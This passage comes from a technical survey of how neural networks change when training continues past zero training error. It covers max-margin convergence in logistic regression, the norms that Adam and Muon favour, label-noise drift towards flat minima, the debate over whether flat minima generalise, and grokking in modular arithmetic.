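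Stern and colleagues also examined the training images that still had a high loss during the second descent. Among these, most of the images the network was learning had correct labels, so Stern and colleagues attribute the recovery to general patterns that are hard to learn. This is hard to reconcile with Chou and colleagues' finding that mislabelled images dominate the final layer's updates at this stage. Both results could be correct, since the first counts images learned by the whole network and the second concerns the direction of change in a single layer.

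If training longer had the same effect as enlarging a linear regression model, variance should fall during the second descent. Heckel and Yilmaz measured variance in the 5-layer network and found that it kept rising as training continued. The improvement must therefore have come from a fall in bias. This would happen if the network were still learning real patterns while its fit to the noise stayed as harmful as before or became worse.

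## Separable classification after zero training error

Linear classification provides the clearest proof that training can keep selecting between solutions after it has fitted every example. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) showed that gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps turning the decision boundary towards one particular position, whatever the starting weights. In linear regression with squared loss, by contrast, the weights stop moving once the fit is exact.

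The model computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the features, and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The training data are separable if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly.

### A loss with no lowest point

An example's margin is its score times its label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The logistic loss of the example is

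loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin)),

which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. A step of gradient descent on the summed loss is

new weights = old weights + step size × sum of (pull × label × input), where pull = 1 / (1 + e^margin).

Each example's contribution to the gradient step shrinks as its margin grows but never reaches zero. The contributions can't cancel, because each has a positive component along any weight vector that classifies every example correctly. The gradient is therefore never zero at finite weights. Small enough steps drive it towards zero, which can only happen if the weights grow without limit.

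Growth in the weights doesn't change any prediction by itself, because doubling the weights doubles every score without changing its sign. Predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, so the theorem concerns which direction they approach.

### The maximum-margin theorem

The normalised margin of a classifier is

normalised margin = smallest margin of any training example / norm of the weights.

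When every example is on the correct side of the boundary, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest example. The maximum-margin separator is the weight direction that maximizes this distance, and a linear support vector machine computes it. It is also the direction of the smallest weights for which every example's label (+1 or -1) times its score is at least 1, so it is the classification counterpart of the minimum-norm solution in regression.

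Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps on separable data the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + r(t),

where ŵ is that smallest set of weights. For almost every data set the remainder r(t) stays bounded, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than ln(ln t). The norm therefore grows like ln t, and for almost every data set the direction approaches the maximum-margin separator with an error of order 1/ln t. The training loss falls much faster, as 1/t.

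The starting weights affect only the remainder, so their influence on the direction fades, whereas in linear regression it is permanent. The theorem requires a step size below a data-dependent limit and a loss whose slope decays exponentially. Soudry and colleagues report that losses with heavier tails can lead to a different separator.

### Why the closest examples take over

Suppose the weights have norm 10 and two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. Their margins are 10 and 20, so the closer example has about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as much influence on the gradient. At norm 20 the ratio is about 485 million. As the weights grow, the more distant example's relative influence approaches zero.

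From then on, each step adds only multiples of the examples closest to the boundary, and these additions eventually outweigh everything added before. If one of these examples has a smaller margin than the others, it contributes more to later steps, which corrects the imbalance. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of non-negative multiples of the closest examples, and a correct separator of this form must be the maximum-margin one.

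The margin m grows logarithmically because each step increases it by about e^(−m). After t steps it is roughly ln t, since ln t grows at the rate 1/t, which equals e^(−ln t).

### Two examples and a million steps

Take two examples of class +1, at (1, 0) and (3, 4), with weights starting at zero, a step size of 1 and no bias term. Both margins start at 0, so both pulls are one half, and the first step gives

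½ × (1, 0) + ½ × (3, 4) = (2, 2).

These weights already classify both examples correctly, but the direction (1, 0) maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. It puts the examples at distances 1 and 3, and the example at (1, 0) can't be further than 1 from any boundary through the origin.

| Steps | Weights | Training loss | Norm | Angle from (1, 0) | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
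| 1 | (2.00, 2.00) | 0.13 | 2.8 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 10 | (2.77, 2.00) | 0.061 | 3.4 | 36° | 0.81 |
| 100 | (4.65, 2.00) | 0.0095 | 5.1 | 23° | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | (6.91, 2.00) | 0.0010 | 7.2 | 16° | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | (13.82, 2.00) | 0.000001 | 14.0 | 8° | 0.99 |

After the first step, the example (3, 4) has a margin of 14 and a pull of less than one millionth. It raises the second weight by about 0.00001 over the remaining steps. The example (1, 0) keeps raising the first weight, which reaches 13.82 after a million steps and matches ln(1,000,000) to two decimal places.

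The change affects predictions even though training error has been zero since step 1. A new input at (1, −2) gets a score of −2 after the first step, so the model puts it in class −1. Around step 50 the first weight passes 4, and the prediction switches to class +1.

The step size of 1 is above the theorem's limit, which is about 0.32 for these two examples. But *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) states the result for any fixed step size when no training input is a combination of the others, a condition these examples meet.

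### How much the extra training achieves

In the example, the angle in radians is about 2/ln t, so getting within one degree of the best direction would take about 10⁵⁰ steps. Most of the delay comes from the shrinking gradient. Methods that enlarge the steps to compensate approach the same separator much faster. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026), dividing each gradient by its size reduces the margin shortfall to order 1/t, compared with 1/ln t for ordinary gradient descent.

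Soudry and colleagues looked for the same effect in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

They present this as an example of improvement that continues after zero training error, but the improvement is very small. The last 2,000 epochs lowered held-out error by 0.02 percentage points. Nearly all of the fall in held-out error came while the network was still making training mistakes.

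The rise in held-out loss follows from the theory, because larger weights make the model more confident everywhere, including where it is wrong. In the two-example model, a class +1 input at (−1, 0) is on the wrong side of the boundary, and its loss grows from about 6.9 after 1,000 steps to about 13.8 after a million. Soudry and colleagues advise against using held-out loss to decide when to stop training, because it can rise while held-out error is still falling.

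### Deep homogeneous networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. The normalised margin becomes the smallest margin divided by the L-th power of the norm of the weights.

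The proof also assumes an exponentially decaying loss, such as the logistic loss, and that the training loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee zero training error. For ReLU networks, it covers only infinitely small training steps. For steps of ordinary size, it requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLUs.

From the point where the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. With infinitely small steps and the loss e^(−margin), the smoothed version is

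ln(1 / training loss) / norm^L,

which differs from the true normalised margin by at most ln(n)/norm^L for n examples. The difference vanishes as the weights grow. So for these networks the time claim is a theorem, if "simpler" means having a larger margin for weights of a given size.

Under the theorem, any direction that the weights settle on is a stationary point of the margin problem, where small changes bring no improvement to first order. Such a point always has the largest possible margin in a linear model, but it may not in a deep network.

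A small network shows that a stationary point need not have the largest margin. Suppose the output is u₁·v₁·x₁ + u₂·v₂·x₂ and the only training example is (1, 2), in class +1. Using only the second feature, with u₂ = v₂, gives a normalised margin of 1, the best possible. Using only the first, with u₁ = v₁, gives one half, but this is also a stationary point. If training starts at u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = 0, then u₂ and v₂ stay at zero because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. Tiny positive starting values for u₂ and v₂ would prevent this here, but Lyu and Li's assumptions do not rule out poor stationary points in general.

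Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits. With a fixed step size, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. The margin also rose in networks with bias terms, which their proof doesn't cover. With longer training, a larger change to an image was needed to alter the network's prediction, for both training and test images.

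### Other optimisers favour other norms

The maximum-margin separator depends on the measure of weight size, and each training algorithm implicitly uses its own. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's recent gradient size, so all the weights move at similar rates. An extreme version uses only the sign of each gradient. In the two-example problem, this version raises both weights by the same amount at every step, so their direction stays at (1, 1).

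That direction is already optimal if the norm is the largest absolute weight, because the margin of the example (1, 0) equals the first weight, which can't exceed that norm. Gradient descent and the sign method both reach zero training error, and their loss approaches zero, but they permanently assign different labels to the input (1, −2).

In practice, Adam adds a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, to the denominator of its update. Early in training, the gradients are much larger than this constant, and the updates resemble the signs of the gradients. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, the updates resemble ordinary gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári worked out the timing for linear classifiers when Adam uses all the data at every step and the two norms favour different directions. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the shift happens after a number of steps proportional to the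 square of ln(1/constant). Reaching a fixed target for the ordinary margin takes far longer, because the number of steps required grows as a power of 1/constant.

In tests on eight artificial data sets, updates with a constant of 10⁻¹¹ had come to resemble gradient descent closely, but 83% of the gap between the two kinds of classifier remained. The late change of direction can lower or raise test error, depending on the data.

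Muon, an optimiser used to train language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it replaces the gradient matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) analyses this ideal form for linear classifiers, where it favours a large margin relative to the spectral norm, the weight matrix's largest singular value.

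Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, found that the usual implementation of Muon, unlike the ideal version, converges to the same maximum-margin separator as gradient descent. The implementation approximates the ideal update with a few polynomial steps and, like Adam, adds a small constant to a divisor. As the gradient shrinks, the constant dominates the divisor, and the update becomes proportional to the gradient. For a single example whose input is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, gradient descent favours diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while ideal Muon favours equal weights. Without the constant, a single step of the cubic approximation gives a ratio of about 1.6, which is optimal for neither the Frobenius nor the spectral norm.

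This result may have little bearing on real training runs. With the usual settings and inputs of norm 1, the basic proof covers only step sizes below about one billionth, and the result describes the limit as training time goes to infinity.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, omit such constants as negligible in practice. They prove that, in smooth homogeneous networks, Adam then favours solutions whose largest weight is small relative to the margin. Ideal Muon favours solutions where the largest spectral norm of any layer is small relative to the margin. Their proof assumes infinitely small steps, a shrinking learning rate and weights that settle on a direction with a positive margin. Like Lyu and Li's theorem, it guarantees only a stationary point.

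| Algorithm | Norm it favours in a linear classifier |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Square root of the sum of squared weights |
| Changing one weight at a time, as in some boosting methods | Sum of absolute weights |
| Adam without the constant | Largest absolute weight |
| Adam with the constant, eventually | Same as gradient descent |
| Ideal Muon | Largest singular value |
| Muon as usually implemented, eventually | Same as gradient descent |

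### What "simple" means here

The weight norm rises throughout the two-example run, from 2.8 after the first step to 14.0 after a million steps, but the norm per unit of margin falls from 1.41 to 1.01. The claim that longer training reduces the norm therefore holds only after rescaling the weights so that the closest example has a margin of 1.

Training also doesn't remove the second weight, which stays at 2.00 and only becomes small relative to the first. A description of the final weights to a fixed precision would be no shorter than a description of the weights after the first step. As in linear regression, the selected function also depends on the units of the features, because changing the units changes which examples are closest to the boundary.

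### Mislabelled examples

The theorem applies to any separable data, even if some labels are wrong. Suppose the true class is +1 whenever the first feature is positive. Nine training examples at (1, 0) are labeled correctly, and a tenth at (1, 0.5) is mislabeled −1. With a step size of 1, the first step gives weights of (4, −0.25), which classify all ten examples as +1, including the mislabeled one.

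Further training also fits the wrong label. When training error first reaches zero, the boundary among inputs of the form (1, x) lies just below x = 0.5. It then moves towards x = 0.25, halfway between the nine correct examples and the mislabelled one, as the weights approach the direction (1, −4). A new input at (1, 0.3) belongs to class +1. The model classifies it correctly when training error first reaches zero but wrongly later. The nine correct examples affect the limiting boundary no more than one would, because the margin depends on where the closest examples are, not how many there are. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that any fixed step size leads to this limit when the closest examples span the data, as they do here.

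Similar damage occurs in larger problems. In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) trained linear classifiers on 972 examples with 3,888 features, after flipping 10% of the labels. Test error fell, then rose as training approached an exact fit.

They also compared how quickly the excess test error, the part above the unavoidable minimum, shrinks as the number of examples n grows. In one case, well-timed early stopping makes it shrink as n^(−2/3), so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many examples. For any linear classifier that fits every label, their lower bound on the excess error shrinks only as 1/ln n when there are about n · ln n features, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues found a similar gap when the labels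 are random but follow a logistic model.

These lower limits apply to every perfect linear fit, so no such fit can do well in these problems. The limits don't show that the maximum-margin separator is a worse choice than other perfect fits. The ideal stopping time in both analyses also depends on the true weights. A practitioner would not know these and would have to use held-out data to decide when to stop.

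Buna and colleagues note that with enough features, every training example can end up equally close to the boundary. The maximum-margin separator is then the same as the minimum-norm regression fit to labels of +1 and −1, and under suitable conditions on the features, it can fit wrong labels with little harm.

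## Noisy gradient descent among perfect fits

With squared loss, plain gradient descent stops at the first exact fit it reaches. Stochastic gradient descent can keep the weights moving if its steps stay random. Over a long run, these steps add up to a slow drift from one perfect fit to another. In the best-understood case, the drift lowers sharpness, so training past zero training error selects simpler models if "simple" means low sharpness. Researchers disagree about whether low sharpness also means a simpler function or a lower test error.

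### A valley of perfect fits

When a model has more weights than training examples, its perfect fits usually form a connected set. Each example removes one dimension, so a model with 1,000 weights and 100 examples typically has a 900-dimensional set of perfect fits.

The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and predicts a·b·x for an input x. If the only training example has input 1 and label 1, then

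loss = ½(ab − 1)².

The perfect fits form the curve ab = 1, which includes (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25). The loss is a valley with this curve as its floor. The gradient is zero everywhere on the floor, so gradient descent stops once it reaches the floor.

The usual measure of sharpness in this theory is the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, which is the sum of the loss's curvature along each weight. On the valley floor it equals a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 16.06 at (4, 0.25). The prediction is more sensitive to b at the sharper point, where raising b by 0.1 raises the prediction by 0.4, compared with 0.1 at (1, 1).

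### How label noise causes the drift

Suppose the algorithm draws a new label at every step, either 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average label is still 1. Unlike the fixed wrong labels in the double descent experiments, this noise keeps changing, so a model can't memorise it.

The weights start at (4, 0.25), and the step size is 0.01. If the label is 2, the weights move to (4.0025, 0.29). If it is 0, they move to (3.9975, 0.21). The second weight moves 16 times as far as the first because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight.

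These two moves cancel on average, but their effects on the next step don't. At b = 0.29 the prediction is 1.16, and the next step lowers a by an average of 0.01 × 0.16 × 0.29 = 0.00046. At b = 0.21 the prediction is 0.84, and the next step raises a by an average of 0.01 × 0.16 × 0.21 = 0.00034. The first weight therefore drifts down, and the second drifts up because training keeps pulling the product back towards 1.

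The update rule for noisy labels in Li, Wang and Arora (2021), *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, gives an exact formula for this model. If r is the prediction minus the noisy label, then

new (a² − b²) = old (a² − b²) × (1 − step size² × r²).

The sign of r makes no difference, so noise in either direction brings the two weights closer together in size. Here r is close to 1 or −1, so the gap between a² and b² shrinks by about 0.01% per step and halves roughly every 7,000 steps. The weights jitter around the approximate average positions given in the table.

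| Steps | Weights | a² − b² | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.00, 0.25) | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| 10,000 | (2.40, 0.42) | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 20,000 | (1.55, 0.64) | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 50,000 | (1.02, 0.98) | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Halving the step size makes the drift four times slower but the initial fitting of the data only two times slower. With small steps, the drift therefore takes much longer than the fitting.

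In this model the drift doesn't change any prediction, since every point on the curve computes the same function. It does reduce the norm of the weights, because a² + b² is also their squared norm. Weight decay would push the weights in the same direction.

### How long the drift takes

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved that this effect occurs in any smooth network trained with squared loss and fresh label noise. Training leaves the neighbourhood of a perfect fit if moving along the set of perfect fits would lower the sharpness at a non-zero rate. With step size η, the weights move about η^0.4 in η^(−1.6) steps. That distance shrinks to zero with the step size, so the theorem describes only the beginning of the drift.

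Two later results cover longer stretches. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, linked many short stretches together. They showed that the weights come close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The strength of the penalty is

step size × noise variance / batch size,

so larger steps and smaller batches favour flat fits more strongly. Their result also covers classification and training with momentum.

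Li, Wang and Arora separated the fast jitter across the valley from the slow drift along it. As the step size η approaches zero, the drift follows a smooth path that lowers the trace. The drift's speed is proportional to η², so it covers a fixed distance in about η^(−2) steps.

The table compares the three results, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. For Damian and colleagues, it assumes fixed noise and batch size and the most favourable loss shape their theorem allows.

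| Result | Steps | Steps at η = 0.01 | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanc and colleagues | η^(−1.6) | 1,600 | The start of the drift |
| Damian and colleagues | η^(−2.5) | 100,000 | Coming near a stationary point |
| Li, Wang and Arora | η^(−2) | 10,000 | The path of the drift |

None of these general theorems guarantees that training finds the flattest fit of all, because a stationary point can be the flattest only among nearby fits.

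### When the drift changes the function

In larger models, the drift can move the model between fits that make different predictions. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in the plane. Five random starts without label noise gave five visibly different curves through the points, while ten starts with label noise all gave simple curves made of nearly straight pieces between the points. In one comparison, the curve was about 5.2 units long without noise and 4.3 with it. In the noisy run, training error first fell almost to zero, and the curve then shortened over a much longer period. This is direct evidence that training past zero training error selects simpler models, in the sense of smoother ones.

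They also trained a model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix from 2,500 measurements. The matrix had rank 5, so about 500 numbers were enough to specify it. Training error quickly reached zero with and without label noise, but test error stayed high without noise and fell to zero with it. In this problem, sharpness is closely related to rank, so lowering sharpness leads towards the matrix that takes the fewest numbers to describe.

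Li, Wang and Arora proved a similar benefit for linear regression in which each coefficient is u² − v², where u and v are trained weights. Suppose there are four features, and three training examples have the inputs (1, 1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1), all with label 1. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) fit perfectly, and so do the minimum-norm coefficients, (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). When every feature is 1 or −1, the lowest sharpness for a given set of coefficients is four times the sum of their absolute values. This is 4 for the first fit and 6 for the second, so the drift is toward the fit that uses one feature.

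If only k of d coefficients are non-zero, label noise lets this model recover them from a number of examples proportional to k · ln d. For k = 50 and d = 10,000, that product is about 460. Gradient descent from large starting weights behaves almost like ordinary linear regression, and with 460 examples its expected error is at least 95% of the error from predicting zero.

The drift can't help in ordinary linear regression, where every perfect fit has the same curvature. Blanc and colleagues likewise found no effect in ReLU networks with only one trainable layer. They also point out that for inputs with more than one dimension, it isn't clear what a "simple" function should be.

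### Whether ordinary training is noisy enough

In most training runs, the randomness comes from the choice of examples in each batch, not from fresh noise added to the labels. With squared loss, this randomness disappears at an exact fit because every example's gradient is zero, so any batch gives a step of zero.

Damian and colleagues used label noise to escape from perfect fits that generalised poorly. They started a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from two sets of weights that already classified every training image correctly. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test error of 24%. The second came from a network that had memorised random labels before learning the true ones, and its test error was 52%. They then trained from each set, flipping labels at random with probability 0.2 and redrawing the flips at each step. With the first set, test error fell to the level that ordinary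 stochastic gradient descent reached from random weights, and with the second it came within one percentage point of that level. Sharpness fell along with test error in both cases.

Ordinary batches can have a similar effect if the model can't fit every example. Blanc and colleagues note that adding noise of +δ or −δ to each label is the same as training on two copies of every example with contradictory labels. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) studied this situation in linear networks in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*. The network learns the target function in roughly the first 1/η steps. After that, noisy labels, a target the network can't represent or unstable training can keep the weights oscillating and moving along the valley. Stable gradient descent on the full data set doesn't have this second phase.

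In their networks, the second phase shrinks the first-layer weights attached to irrelevant inputs. This makes the network easier to interpret but doesn't necessarily improve its predictions. In one experiment, full-batch and small-batch training reached similar losses, but only small-batch training clearly removed the irrelevant inputs from the first layer.

The fixed wrong labels in the double descent experiments provide this kind of noise only until the network memorises them. Batch noise need not lower any single measure of sharpness. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which stochastic gradient descent without label noise cycles through perfect fits forever.

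### Adam lowers a different sharpness

The choice of optimiser affects the drift as it affects the margin in separable classification. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, proved that with label noise, Adam also drifts for about η^(−2) steps but lowers

√h₁ + √h₂ + … ,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the curvatures of the loss along the individual weights. Stochastic gradient descent lowers the sum of the curvatures themselves. Suppose one perfect fit has curvatures of 9 and 0 and another has 4 and 4. Stochastic gradient descent favours the second, since 8 is less than 9, while Adam favours the first, since 3 is less than 4. In the two-weight model, Adam's measure is a + b for positive weights, so both algorithms favour (1, 1).

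Adam's measure favors fits that concentrate curvature in a few weights. In the example with four features, its lowest value is 2 for the fit that uses one feature and 4.7 for the minimum-norm solution, a larger relative gap than between 4 and 6. Li, Wen and Lyu tested this preference on a problem with 10,000 coefficients, 50 of them non-zero. Adam's test loss dropped sharply to near zero at about 420 training examples, while stochastic gradient descent's fell more gradually as the training set grew.

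The same preference was harmful in networks trained to recover a low-rank matrix. Adam reached a lower value of its own measure than stochastic gradient descent, but its trace and test loss were higher. The theory also assumes that Adam averages squared gradients over increasingly long periods as the step size shrinks, and it leaves out weight decay.

### The case for flat minima

The idea that flat fits generalise well is older than these theorems. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used it to explain why networks trained with large batches often predict worse. They proposed that the noise of small batches knocks the weights out of sharp minima, while large-batch training gets stuck in them. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the data. Sharpness in the table is the largest rise in loss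 they found within a small box around the final weights, as a percentage of one plus the loss at those weights.

| Network and data | Test error, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 2.0% / 2.2% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 10.8% / 12.7% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 36.9% / 42.2% | 12.8 / 422 |

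Large batches gave sharper minima and higher test error every time, but larger increases in sharpness did not always come with larger increases in test error. Sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 on the handwritten digits, where test error barely changed, but only by a factor of about 33 on CIFAR-100, where test error rose by more than five percentage points. Keskar and colleagues narrowed the gap in test error with remedies such as altering the training images, but the minima stayed relatively sharp. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later work that attributed the gap to large-batch training making fewer weight updates and eliminated it by adjusting the number of updates.

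Keskar and colleagues also connect flatness with description length. If the loss hardly changes when the weights move, a few digits per weight are enough to record the model. However, the trace alone doesn't determine the number of digits. Moving from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25), the second weight needs two more binary digits to keep the prediction equally accurate, but the first needs two fewer, so the total is unchanged if both weights have the same fixed range. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, early proponents of flat minima, warned that a short description requires a minimum to be equally flat for each weight.

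### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive factor and dividing the next layer by it changes the sharpness without changing any prediction. In the two-weight model, a factor of 4 turns (1, 1) into (4, 0.25) and raises the sharpness from 2 to 16.06. A factor of 100 raises it to about 10,000. Rescaling can therefore make a fit that generalises well arbitrarily sharp.

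Measuring the size of the flat region instead doesn't distinguish between the fits. The strip where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1 follows the whole curve and has infinite area, so every fit on the curve counts as infinitely flat. Dinh and colleagues prove the same for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019), Hubinger suggested flat minima as a possible reason interpolation works so well. The post cited this objection, and Hubinger later added that it might not be decisive. Rescaling proves that some sharp fits generalize well, but training may rarely reach them. In the two-weight model, label noise steadily undoes the rescaling.

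### Recent evidence on both sides

Rescaling can lower sharpness only so far. In the two-weight model, no rescaling of a perfect fit brings its sharpness below 2. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, therefore ask only whether the flattest perfect fits generalise, not whether flat fits do in general. They study two-layer networks with ReLU and similar units, on normally distributed inputs whose labels depend on only a few directions.

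They identify a class of bad fits whose first-layer weights point away from those directions. In a ReLU network, even after the best rescaling, such a fit is sharper than the flattest fit by a factor of about √n, or 100 for n = 10,000 examples. They also prove that every fit within a constant factor of the lowest sharpness has a small test error if the labels contain little noise and the network can represent the target closely. This result covers labels that are sums of functions that each depend on one direction. It does not cover fits that are only moderately flat.

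The guarantee depends on the data and the model. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) constructs problems with a smooth, bowl-shaped loss in which flat minima predict badly however much data there is, while sharp ones predict as well as possible. An algorithm designed to seek flat minima finds one quickly in these problems but can still predict badly. Vardhan and colleagues reply that the loss functions are artificial and that the construction needs inputs made of zeros and ones, with some feature equal to zero in every example.

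In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured the sharpness of image networks, including with measures that rescaling the layers doesn't affect. Networks trained with weight decay, altered images or a method meant to find flat minima often ended up sharper than networks trained without these aids, yet generalised better. Among the networks trained without them, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test performance. Flatness may therefore help to compare networks trained in the same way, but lead to the wrong conclusion when the training methods differ.

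They suggest that a minimum can be sharper because the task requires a more complex function. In their artificial classification problems, networks that had to draw tighter boundaries between the classes reached sharper minima, even when they made no test errors. Training without these aids often makes a network more certain of its training labels. That certainty flattens the usual classification loss, which may explain part of the result for image networks.

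## Modular arithmetic and generalisation long after memorisation

A small network trained on an arithmetic table can fit every training example early, get almost every new example wrong for a long time, and then get almost all of them right. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name for this delayed generalisation. The improvement after zero training error is far larger than any in the image experiments. For one task, researchers know in detail the method the network eventually uses.

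### A table with half its entries missing

Modular arithmetic works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 11. The count returns to 0 after 11, so 9 + 5 = 2. Modulo 97, the count returns to 0 after 96. Division reverses multiplication, so 3 divided by 5 is 2 modulo 7, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3 more than 7.

Power and colleagues' main example was the division table modulo 97, which has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. They trained a two-layer Transformer with about 400,000 weights on a random half of the entries and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it.

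The data had no wrong labels. Training error was close to zero within 1,000 steps, but test error stayed near 99%, the level of guessing, until about 100,000 steps and approached zero only after nearly a million.

The delay depends on how much of the table is used for training. When Power and colleagues trained on 25–30% of a table for combining reorderings of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test error fell closer together in time. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the available steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

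### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer Transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7. One seventh of a full turn is 51.4°, so 3 becomes A = 154.3° and 5 becomes B = 257.1°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.90, 0.43) for A and (−0.22, −0.97) for B. It then combines them using two standard identities:

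cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62,

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78.

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle for the correct answer, 1. The network's last layer scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and A + B. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours also score fairly high, so the network repeats the calculation at several rotation speeds and adds the scores. The table shows the effect of adding a second speed, at which each unit is two sevenths of a turn.

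| Answer | Score at first speed | Score at second speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Modulo 113, the slowest speed alone would give the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five speeds of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 of a turn per unit. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

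To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed individual speeds from the network's output. The loss rose greatly when they removed any of the five and fell by 70% when they removed everything else, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. Networks with other random starting weights used the same method at different speeds. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. The method is not limited to Transformers trained on symbols, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image generator that grokked addition on pictures of numbers.

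### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Knowing the final method allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it earlier in training. They measured the network's loss using only the five speeds, which shows how well the general method already works. They also measured its training loss without those speeds, which shows how far it still relies on memorised answers. Training had three phases:

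- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss fell, and the network made no use of the five speeds.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The network came to depend on the five speeds for the training examples. The norm of its weights fell, but its test loss hardly changed.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The network lost its memorised answers, the norm fell sharply and test loss suddenly dropped.

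The sudden improvement is therefore the end of a gradual change. The network had largely built the general method before its test error fell, but the memorised part was still adding wrong scores for new pairs.

In this experiment, training past zero training error reduced the network's norm and presumably its description length, so the network became simpler by both measures. Listing the answers to 3,831 training pairs takes about 26,000 bits, whereas the rule for addition is equally short for any number of pairs. But Nanda and colleagues trained with strong weight decay, so the deliberate penalty on large weights could explain why the network became simpler.

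### Why weight decay favours the general method

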